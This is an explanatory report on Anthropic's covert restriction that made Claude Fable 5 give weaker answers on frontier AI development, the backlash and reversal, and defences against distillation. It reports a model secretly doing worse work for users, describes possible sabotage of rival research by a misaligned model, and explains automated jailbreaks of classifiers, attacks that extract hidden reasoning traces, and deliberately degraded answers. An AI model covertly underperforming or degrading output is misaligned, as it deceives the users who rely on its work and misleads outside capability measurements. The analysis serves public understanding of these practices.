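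Anthropic didn't say which method it had chosen or how much worse the answers would be. Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the company as expecting "minimal behavioral impact" apart from making Claude less effective at frontier model development. That may have been hard to achieve, since the revised system card reports that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and signs of apparent distress. Anthropic tracks such signs in case its models have experiences that matter morally. The launched version showed no more apparent distress than the unrestricted model, but Anthropic didn't report a similar comparison for mistakes in ordinary programming.

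### The protest and the reversal

Anthropic's launch announcement described the restrictions on hacking, biology and distillation, but the hidden restriction appeared only in the 319-page system card. Many researchers were furious when they learned of it. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) quotes Lambert calling the loss of access "appalling" and saying it made Anthropic look "anti-science". Jeremy Howard, who heads the nonprofit research group Fast AI, said Anthropic had chosen "the opposite of the safe path".

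Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, worried that the policy would hurt the reputation of AI safety. Goldman reports that he said it greatly strengthened the argument that safety had been "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* also lists Will Brown of Prime Intellect, an open-source AI startup, among the critics.

Anthropic announced late on Wednesday 10 June, the day after the launch, that it would stop hiding the restriction, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. The company told Wired, "We made the wrong tradeoff and we apologize for not getting the balance right." Through its developer account, ClaudeDevs, it said that from that week Opus 4.8 would answer flagged requests, as it already did for hacking and biology, and that users would see a notice every time.

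Anthropic revised the system card on 11 June. A day later it suspended Fable 5 for everyone because of the American export control order, so researchers had little chance to try either version that month.

Anthropic apologized for the secrecy but not for withholding help. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* points out that Anthropic was making the restriction visible without withdrawing it. Willison welcomed the change but said it would be much better to drop the restriction entirely. Lambert credited Anthropic with acting quickly, though he said this didn't fully repair the trust it had broken.

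### What the visible version does

People who use Fable 5 in Anthropic's own apps now see a notice when a less capable model answers a flagged request. API customers get a refusal with a reason by default, but can set up another model to answer instead. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists the reason as "frontier_llm" and warns that harmless machine learning work can trigger it.

If an API customer has set up a fallback model, Anthropic may respond to one flag by sending the rest of the conversation straight to that model for about an hour. In the apps, the less capable model stays selected until the user switches back, according to Anthropic's help page for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. For those models, the classifiers also check files, search results and anything else Claude reads, so a paper about training methods could trigger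 the restriction even if the user's question was harmless.

Anthropic has kept the restriction on some later models but not all.

| Model | Restricts help with frontier model development? | What happens to a flagged request |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | Yes | A less capable model answers, or the API refuses |
| Claude Mythos 5 | No | Not applicable |
| Claude Opus 5 | No | Not applicable |
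| Claude Opus 5.5 | Yes | Opus 5 answers, or the API refuses |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic doesn't say | Unclear |

Mythos 5 is available only to vetted partners. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* says Mythos 5 doesn't include these classifiers, so only the contract stops a partner from using it to build a competing model. Sonnet 5.5 has safety classifiers, but Anthropic's documentation doesn't make clear whether they cover frontier model development.

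For Opus 5.5, Anthropic gives the example of writing kernels for certain AI chips. A kernel is a small program that carries out one kind of calculation on a chip. Faster kernels make it cheaper both to train a model and to run a finished one, and many companies run models without training any. This may be why Fable 5's filters caught SemiAnalysis's programming for graphics chips.

Anthropic now says less about its reasons for the restriction. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published in September, has no section on the restriction like the one in the June card. The help page for the Fable models still lists the restriction and explains how Anthropic charges for flagged requests.

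### Whether Anthropic's safety policy required the restriction

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* didn't require it to withhold this help. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of the policy's threshold for automated AI research. The company's staff had used the model extensively in their daily work, and it didn't seem close to replacing them, especially the senior ones. METR tested Mythos 5 and thought it probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

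Anthropic said the model didn't speed up AI research enough to cross the threshold, but was already providing a meaningful speedup, mostly in engineering. The examples of restricted work are mostly engineering too. A rival could gain from that help long before Claude could replace a senior scientist, so restricting the model may be consistent with saying it falls below the threshold.

Anthropic had therefore recognized that selling its models to customers could speed up AI research elsewhere, although its safety policy didn't require it to consider this. The concern still came from its safety work, because it was raised in the February risk report, one of the regular reports the policy requires.

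The system card also mentions the restriction when it assesses a different risk, that a misaligned Claude might sabotage research at another large AI developer. Anthropic can't monitor Claude as closely there as it can internally. It counted the restriction as a moderate protection because other frontier developers would have less reason to use Fable 5 for important research. It thought sabotage was unlikely anyway, and rated the overall risk from misaligned behaviour as very low.

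This reason would have fitted the hidden version badly, because Anthropic would have had Claude secretly do worse work on a rival's research to reduce the risk of Claude secretly undermining it. Sabotage by a misaligned model would be more dangerous, because nobody would have chosen it or set its limits, but the rival would have found both equally hard to notice.

### Whether Anthropic should withhold the help

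The difficulty of enforcing terms of service gives some support to filtering requests. If Anthropic relied on its terms alone, a developer that respects them wouldn't ask Claude to design its training pipeline, while one that opens accounts under false names would get the help and gain an advantage over its more honest competitors. A filter applies to both developers and acts before Claude gives any help, whereas banning an account stops only future requests.

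But a company willing to create thousands of fraudulent accounts may also be willing to disguise its requests. It could divide a training pipeline into small pieces that look like ordinary programming and ask for each one separately. The filter would then work best against people who don't hide what they are doing. Disguising the work would still take time, particularly if the company wanted Claude to run a long project by itself and so had to show it the whole codebase.

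Critics mainly object that the restriction protects Anthropic's business. Lambert said it showed an intention "to protect, or entrench, their current lead". Willison objected to Anthropic slowing research that might conflict with its own goals. Anthropic's researchers can use the same model without the restriction, which therefore slows work on frontier models everywhere except at Anthropic.

Some of Anthropic's wording supports the critics. Anthropic calls the measures "competitive use safeguards" in the system card's section on model welfare. In its API documentation, it explains the hacking and biology categories by the harm a request could cause, but explains the frontier model development category by its commercial terms, which restrict help with competing models. The restriction also applies to careful developers, though Anthropic could exempt them if it were worried only about rivals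 with weak safeguards.

Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic has "fully legitimate reasons" to withhold this help, even if some of them are commercial. Few companies would sell a rival the tools to overtake them. Lambert also accepts that Anthropic is within its rights, but he objects more to presenting a commercial decision as a safety measure. Anthropic probably had both safety and commercial motives, since it had described the danger four months before the launch and also stood to gain. The restriction isn't strong evidence that its safety concern was sincere, because it affected too little traffic to cost Anthropic much revenue.

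Another objection is that the filter can't distinguish a large project from a small one. The code for spreading training over eight chips looks much like the code for spreading it over eight thousand, and it may not show who is paying for the chips. A doctoral student who trains a small model to study how it learns could therefore trigger a restriction meant for OpenAI. Lambert was especially concerned about the few people outside the leading companies who help the public understand AI. Their work hardly counts in an estimate based on traffic.

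Anthropic's classifiers could also slow safety research. Some safety researchers build pretraining pipelines to test whether removing dangerous material from the data makes a model safer, and others retrain models to study deception. Slowing these projects could work against Anthropic's aim of giving safety research time to keep up. Anthropic said the classifiers narrowly target frontier model development and shouldn't affect the vast majority of AI research.

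It also admitted that it had put robustness and coverage ahead of precision in order to launch Fable 5 sooner. The effects were easiest to see in subjects other than AI research. Understanding AI found that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to Opus 4.8, though Fable 5 answered it normally soon afterwards. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of programming and other tasks done by typing commands to a computer, Fable 5 switched to Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of attempts. That figure covers all the classifiers, and most of those switches may have been unrelated to AI research.

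Anthropic said in September that frontier model development was among the categories with the fewest mistakes. Its help page refers to low false positive rates, while its API documentation refers to low volumes, which could just mean that few customers ask about the subject. An AI researcher can't tell from either statement how likely it is that a flag on their own work is a mistake.

Anthropic's help page describes verification programmes that give approved organisations more access for hacking and biology, but it lists none for AI research. AI researchers whose requests are wrongly flagged can edit the request, use the less capable model or report the mistake. Anthropic also says it is starting to consider how much it trusts an account, which might help an established university. A verification programme could assess trust more openly by asking applicants how much computing power they have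 and what they plan to build.

### How much the restriction withholds

The restriction affects a rival less than a complete ban would, because an older Claude model, Opus 4.8, is still available. One of Anthropic's tests measures how much a model can speed up the software that trains a small language model. Mythos 5 made training about 70 times faster on average, and Opus 4.8 made it about 33 times faster. A training run that originally took 70 minutes would take one minute after Mythos 5's changes and just over two after Opus 4.8's.

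Opus 4.8 could probably do better if prompted to keep going. Anthropic found that it usually stopped after one further round of improvements, and that its best attempts came close to those of Opus 4.7, which averaged a speedup of about 51 times. The test uses a small model on fixed hardware, so it can't show how much either model would help with a training run on thousands of chips. But it suggests that a rival who loses access to Fable 5 could still get part of the same help from the Opus models.

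The substitute has also improved. Anthropic says Opus 5 is better than Opus 4.8 in every area, and it sells Opus 5 without the restriction. When Opus 5.5 flags a request, Opus 5 answers it. If Anthropic keeps to this pattern, rivals will be able to use each level of ability for AI research once Anthropic has something better. A delay of about one generation of models could matter in a close race, though a rival could go to another company in the meantime.

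### Whether Anthropic should have hidden the restriction

A hidden restriction is harder to get around than a visible one. People who look for jailbreaks often automate the search, sending thousands of versions of a request and building on those that come closest to working. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute have published a method of this kind that worked against Anthropic's classifiers. An attacker can tell from a visible refusal that an attempt has failed, but learns much less from an answer that is slightly worse than usual. A rival that didn't know about the restriction might also waste weeks on poor code instead of switching to another model.

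Anthropic reduced the advantage of secrecy by publishing the policy. A rival with many accounts could give Claude the same programming task twice, once as part of a frontier training project and once with an innocent description, and compare how fast the code ran. A student with one account and a small budget would find this comparison much harder, so the secrecy worked best against the people Anthropic had least reason to stop.

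Anthropic also chose visible restrictions for hacking and biology, where misleading an attacker might be more valuable. A criminal given subtly broken malware could lose days trying to make it work. If the benefits of secrecy outweighed its drawbacks for AI research, Anthropic needed to explain why they didn't for hacking and biology.

The clearest harm of secretly withholding help is that it can cause errors nobody can trace. A researcher might ask Claude to program two training methods and test which is better. If the system flags the request for only one method, Claude may write slower or less effective code for it, and the researcher will conclude that the method is worse. They might publish the result, and other researchers might abandon a good idea. A visible switch to Opus 4.8 could cause the same difference in quality, but the researcher would know to repeat the test with one model.

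Willison described this as a model that "silently corrupts its replies". Anthropic had said only that it would limit effectiveness and that Claude would still respond helpfully, so it may not have intended Claude to introduce mistakes. The distinction makes little difference to the user, because code that trains a model badly is a problem whether Claude wrote a bug or left out an improvement.

The loss of trust also spread far beyond the 0.03% of traffic that Anthropic expected to affect. Customers couldn't tell whether their requests were included, so anyone whose work was close to AI research had reason to doubt every disappointing answer. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that he couldn't trust the best model in the world for his own work. He called a model that becomes less intelligent without its user's knowledge "categorically misaligned AI", and warned that a developer could next have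 a model silently manipulate a workplace whose activities it considered unsafe. Engadget reports that users also worried about paying for work that Claude had deliberately done badly.

Secrecy would also have made the filter harder to improve. When users see that Claude has flagged an innocent question, they complain, and Anthropic can correct the classifier. If the restriction were hidden, users wouldn't know what to report, and outsiders couldn't easily tell if Anthropic later extended it to other subjects.

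The restriction could also have distorted independent measurements of AI research automation. METR tested a version of Mythos 5 before its release, but most academics have to use the model sold to customers. If they had tested Fable 5's ability to build training systems, they might have measured its restricted performance and concluded that it was worse at AI research than it was. Governments and safety researchers rely on such tests to judge how close AI is to automating its own development.

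Anthropic now has a more open way to discourage people from probing the filter. It charges for requests that it refuses as frontier model development, even if Claude hasn't written anything, but doesn't do the same for hacking requests. Anthropic says the charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens at launch, so 100,000 refused requests of 2,000 tokens each would have cost $2,000. That wouldn't stop a company that trains frontier models, though refused requests also count towards the limit on how many it can send. Researchers whose harmless requests trigger the filter are charged too.

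## Technical and government measures against rival access

During 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI added several defences to stop rivals learning from their models, including charging for refused requests. They also ban whole networks of accounts, check customers' identities, protect reasoning traces and keep some models off general sale. Nearly all of these measures target distillation. The American government has mostly offered advice.

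### Linking accounts and checking identities

A single request from a distillation campaign can look like an ordinary customer's, so companies selling API access look for linked accounts. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* lists signs such as repeated or similar prompts, shared means of payment and the timing of requests. Once a company finds the links, it can ban the whole network. Banning accounts one at a time achieves little because the proxy services replace each account they lose, as Anthropic explained in February.

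Banning even a large group of accounts may only interrupt a campaign. After Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it attributed to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to another pool. Anthropic has since become faster, and sometimes bans accounts less than two hours after a campaign starts. OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts every week, and that the pace rose markedly in the summer. That number is hard to interpret because it rises both when OpenAI gets better at finding such accounts and when there are more to find.

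In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI also suggested that sellers compare what a subscriber pays with how much they use, and watch for new accounts that immediately use as much as they can. The agencies say Chinese companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers, which would produce both patterns. But a legitimate company that has just switched from another provider could also use a new account heavily from the first day.

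Identity checks take place when a customer opens an account. In February Anthropic tightened them for educational, research and startup accounts, which it considers high-risk, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns*. Strict checks make it harder for a rival to pose as a university laboratory, but they don't help against stolen credentials, because the account belongs to a real customer who has already passed. Anthropic says proxy services often use API keys stolen from legitimate companies. In a hacking case it described in September, the attackers used one stolen AI key for about three weeks.

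### Guarding the reasoning trace

Anthropic and OpenAI hide their models' full reasoning and may show customers a summary instead. The model still needs its earlier reasoning as a conversation continues, so the company encrypts the reasoning and sends it to the customer's software, which can't read it but returns it with the next message. The company therefore doesn't have to store the reasoning.

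Encrypting a model's reasoning has a weakness because a model can still read the reasoning and might be induced to repeat it. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* describes an August paper, *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, in which researchers got weaker models to write out the encrypted reasoning of stronger ones. The researchers tested OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and reported the flaw to all three companies, after which the same attacks no longer worked.

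The companies now restrict where customers can use encrypted reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the company's API checks whether the reasoning is returned with the same instructions, tools and earlier messages that produced it. If anything has changed, the API returns an error or, if the customer has chosen this option, deletes the reasoning and lets the model continue without it. On several models, only the account that created the reasoning or a linked account can reuse it, which makes a banned account's saved transcripts less useful to the account that replaces it.

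Anthropic first applied the check on earlier messages to API accounts opened on or after 31 August, where it saw the most abuse. Older accounts remain exempt on Opus 5.5 and some other models, but not on Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2. OpenAI does something similar in its GPT-6.2 models. If a customer rewrites an earlier message, the system discards the reasoning that followed it, and older models with weaker protection can't read the GPT-6.2 models' reasoning.

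Developers use classifiers to detect requests meant to make a model reveal its reasoning. Anthropic uses a two-stage classifier on Sonnet 5.5 and recent Opus and Fable models, but not necessarily on less capable ones. OpenAI screens requests and outputs, including data that the model passes to other software, and trains the model to recognise and refuse extraction attempts.

None of this stops a rival from saving ordinary answers. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes an experiment on how much the hidden reasoning adds. OpenAI trained two copies of a student model on a teacher model's work in programming and defensive security. One copy's training data included the teacher's exact reasoning, while the other's contained only what customers normally get: final answers, summaries of the reasoning and the model's interactions with tools.

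After the first round of fine-tuning, the student model trained on the exact reasoning usually did better than the other student. After further training, it did better only when it could use the most computing power OpenAI tested, and did worse with less. OpenAI still thinks that protecting reasoning can limit the transfer of hacking skills. But a serious rival would normally train its model further, so hiding the reasoning may hinder it less than the first comparison suggests.

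### The results Anthropic and OpenAI report

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) says early evidence suggests that the company's new methods have cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. The figure refers to reasoning tokens. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* quotes Anthropic as saying the number extracted was "10 to 100 times lower than it was before". Anthropic also reported a false positive rate below 0.1% and said it had banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation.

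Anthropic measured all of this itself, and no independent auditor has checked it. It can count only the extraction it recognises, so its totals before and after the change would both omit any campaign it never noticed. According to KultureGeek, Anthropic acknowledges that it hasn't yet seen an extremely sophisticated and persistent attack on the new defences. The company also doesn't know how long they will work against new techniques, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*. The closest thing to outside confirmation is the November report, based on one unnamed person, that better safeguards had helped delay Zhipu's GLM-5.5.

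A rival might also manage with a tenth of the data. Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba, and a reduction of 90 to 99% would leave between 1.5 and 15 million. Nathan Lambert estimated that a typical distillation project involves around a million prompts with good answers, though exchanges and prompts aren't directly comparable. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, so the benefit would probably fall by less than the number of tokens.

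OpenAI tested its defences with automated attacks from six different models, which adapted their attempts to the system's responses.

| What the attacker tried to recover | Success against GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | Success against GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| Reasoning from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

An attacker needs about two attempts for each piece of earlier reasoning at a success rate of 54%, and about 500 at 0.2%, which would be expensive and conspicuous. However, one method can work much better than the rest even when the average success rate is low. Anthropic describes a developer that sent more than 12,000 requests, each testing a different technique, and then used the few that had worked in a larger campaign. To stop such an attacker, the seller has to notice the testing and close the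 accounts before the campaign grows.

### Making the answers worse to learn from

The American agencies also recommend that companies "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation, to make the collected data less useful. Savani, Trockman and colleagues had proposed a way to do this in *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025). Their method relies on a model often having several acceptable ways to continue a sentence, some of which are less useful for training a student model.

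The seller keeps a small model of its own as a stand-in for the rival's student. Let $\theta$ be the stand-in's weights, $\ell(\theta)$ its loss on a set of test problems and $q_\theta$ its probabilities for the next token. For each possible next token $y$, the seller calculates

$$\Delta(y) = \nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta)\cdot\nabla_\theta \log q_\theta(y \mid \text{text so far})$$

A small training step on $y$ would change the stand-in's loss by roughly $\Delta(y)$ times the size of the step. If $\Delta(y)$ is positive, learning from that token would make the stand-in worse at the test problems. The teacher, whose normal probabilities are $p$, then chooses its next token from

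$$\tilde p(y) \propto p(y)\,e^{\lambda \Delta(y)}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how strongly to favour harmful tokens. Suppose two words are equally suitable, with $\Delta$ at 1 for one and −1 for the other. With $\lambda$ at 1, the teacher picks the harmful word about 88% of the time instead of half the time. A word that would ruin the answer usually has a very low $p$, so the teacher still rarely chooses it. Computing the gradient for every token would be too slow, but comparing two slightly different copies of the stand-in gives a good approximation.

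In tests with small open models on mathematics problems, students learned much less from the altered reasoning than from ordinary reasoning when the teacher's accuracy was similar. A higher $\lambda$ harms the student more but eventually makes the teacher's answers worse too. The method also depends on the stand-in resembling the rival's real student, which the seller has never seen.

Later tests of related defences gave mixed results. Ma and colleagues found that rewriting the traces worked well, but *DistillGuard* found that even removing them made little difference on two of its three tests. Spoiling the traces may therefore not protect the skills measured by those two tests either.

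The subtle alterations that the agencies recommended pose a practical difficulty for Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies already hide the full reasoning, so they would have to alter the summary or the answer, and paying customers use the answer. The agencies say the Chinese companies run sophisticated quality checks to detect such countermeasures. A wrongly suspected customer might have no such checks and would get worse output without knowing it. In June, three months before the agencies made their recommendation, Anthropic apologised for hiding a similar restriction on AI research.

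### Keeping the model off general sale

A seller can also limit a model to customers it has vetted, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5. In its September report, Anthropic said that all the distillation campaigns it had found since February targeted models on general sale, and that it had seen no attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, an earlier restricted model. We would expect this if vetting works, since a proxy service can't open thousands of throwaway Mythos accounts.

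But it doesn't prove that nobody tried, because someone using a partner's stolen credentials might look like the partner. Rivals also had little reason to seek access to Mythos 5 while they could buy access to Fable 5, the same model with stricter safeguards. Mythos Preview is slightly better evidence, because for a while no model on general sale matched it.

Zhipu's abandoned attempt to distil Fable 5's hacking skills is more direct evidence that safeguards changed what a rival developer did. Anthropic says Zhipu turned instead to models with weaker cyber safeguards. Zhipu still acquired hacking skills, however. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that it extracted them from leading American models to build GLM-5.3. The US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable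 open-weight model so far.

Strong safeguards on one model therefore achieve much less while comparable models have weaker ones. The case also concerns hacking requests, which are easier to recognise than ordinary programming requests, so Zhipu's failure doesn't show that Fable 5 would have resisted a rival that collected only harmless coding answers.

### Purchased conversations and other sellers

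Proxy services often save their users' conversations without permission, and Anthropic says some developers buy these records. The model provider sees only a programmer asking ordinary questions and can't tell that the answers will later become training data. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) calls this route elusive for that reason. Shutting down proxies reduces the supply of conversations, and encrypting the model's reasoning makes the remaining ones less valuable to buyers, who can read the answers but not the full reasoning.

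Cloud platforms and aggregators, which offer many companies' models through one service, create another gap. The agencies say some aggregators automatically obscure information about their users, so a model's developer can't easily link the accounts behind the requests. They also say the Chinese companies' software automatically switches to another route when a seller blocks one. Anthropic has extended its checks on encrypted reasoning to Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's platforms. OpenAI said in September that it had not yet given partner-hosted versions of its models the same protections as its own services, but that this was its next step.

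A blocked rival can also use a different model. Lambert argues in Interconnects that most distillation is fairly mundane processing and refining of existing data, which many APIs can do, though one API tends to be best. Losing access to Claude would matter less for that work than for distilling a skill in which Claude is far ahead.

### Which defences affect research help

Most of these defences don't stop rivals from using a model to help with their research. An engineer who wants a bug fixed can use the corrected code without seeing the reasoning behind it.

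| Defence | Effect on distillation | Effect on research help |
|---|---|---|
| Linking and banning accounts | Slows large campaigns | Little, if the rival uses few accounts |
| Identity and ownership checks | Stop rivals that use their real names | The same |
| Classifiers for reasoning extraction | Protect reasoning, not answers | Almost none |
| Summaries and encryption | Protect reasoning, not answers | Almost none |
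| Altered answers | Could spoil the training data | Could spoil the code, if the seller suspects the customer |
| Selling only to vetted customers | Strong, unless a partner leaks access | The same |
| Filters on AI research requests | Little | Block or weaken some of it |

The volume of requests is also little help in identifying a rival. Suppose 300 engineers at a rival each run five coding sessions a day, with 40 requests in each. They would send 60,000 requests a day, less than 4% of the daily average that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba. Any software company with 300 engineers might send as many.

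Identity checks and vetting are more useful here because they depend on who the customer is, not on what it asks for. For the same reason, they would bar a rival's payroll staff as well as its researchers. Filters such as the one on Fable 5 are more selective, but they have to distinguish frontier model development from ordinary machine learning.

Defences against distillation don't stop rivals from using a model for AI research, and this gap matters more as models improve. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra is its first externally released model to meet the High threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI strengthened its defences against distillation in the same release, but its safety framework requires no limits on customers' AI research at that level. A rival may therefore find GPT-6.2 Astra harder to copy than its predecessor but more useful for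 research.

### Costs to other customers

Even a false positive rate below 0.1% can disrupt an AI agent's work, because an agent makes many requests in one session. If the rate applies to each request and the mistakes are independent, a session of 50 harmless requests could have up to a 5% chance of at least one wrongful block. In practice, the mistakes probably fall mostly on customers whose work resembles extraction, such as researchers who study how models reason. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for some blocked requests when it estimates that the filter's error rate is below 0.1%.

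The new check that protects encrypted reasoning has also broken some legitimate software. Many programs shorten a long conversation by replacing its older messages with a summary, which the check can treat as tampering. Developers have to rewrite that code or let Anthropic delete the reasoning, which can raise their bill by making the model write considerably more. Anthropic offers its own summarising tool as a replacement. It says that unchanged conversations are cheaper to process, and that limiting reasoning to one account protects private information in leaked transcripts.

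When a company hides a model's reasoning, researchers can't check how the model reached its answer, or whether the summary shown in its place is faithful to that reasoning. No new tool solves this problem. The company could give trusted researchers access to the full traces, but the researchers would have to pass the kind of identity check that small groups often find hardest.

Anthropic also loses money on its defences, and says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. A trillion output tokens from Opus 5.5 would cost $20 million at the list price, though much of the traffic was probably input tokens, which are cheaper. The lost revenue makes it harder to argue that the defences are purely for show.

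### What governments have done

The American agencies mainly recommend detecting suspicious accounts and prompts, altering the answers given to suspected distillers, and sharing information across model developers, cloud platforms and aggregators. Companies can ignore these recommendations. OpenAI already shares signs of attack with other developers, and gave its September findings to government channels and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and Microsoft.

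Competition law limits how far AI developers can cooperate to restrict rivals' access. Telling a competitor that a group of accounts uses stolen cards is unlikely to cause legal trouble, but exchanging prices or lists of ordinary customers could, as could agreeing not to serve a particular rival. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from antitrust claims when they exchange information about cyber threats. But its definition of a threat excludes conduct that only breaches a consumer service's terms, so it applies more clearly to campaigns involving fraud than to a customer who trains on the outputs without deceiving anyone. Congress let the law lapse for several weeks in 2025 before reviving it temporarily.

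Existing law gives the companies some claims against distillers. LawAI, a research institute, thinks a trade secret theft claim is very unlikely to succeed. It considers the use of false identities and other ways around access limits more serious legally, because they could support a civil or criminal case under American computer fraud law. Enforcing a judgment against a company in China would also be a problem.

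Treasury Secretary Bessent threatened sanctions in July, and some members of Congress have tried to penalise companies that distil American models without permission. Tom's Hardware reported in September that the efforts in Congress had produced nothing official, and it isn't clear that this had changed by December. Past restrictions give reason to doubt how much sanctions would achieve. In 2019 the Commerce Department put SenseTime on its Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to named organisations, and it added Zhipu in January 2025. Anthropic says both companies later used Claude anyway. Sanctions that cut a developer off from banks and foreign customers would hurt it more, but they could also disrupt American companies that build on Chinese open-weight models, as Cursor did with Kimi.

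Export controls on chips limit what a rival can do with the data or code it obtains, but they don't stop it from sending requests. The export order that took Fable 5 off sale in June 2026 did stop requests, but it stopped them for every customer, including Americans. It blocked research help along with all other uses, whereas defences against distillation don't block research help.
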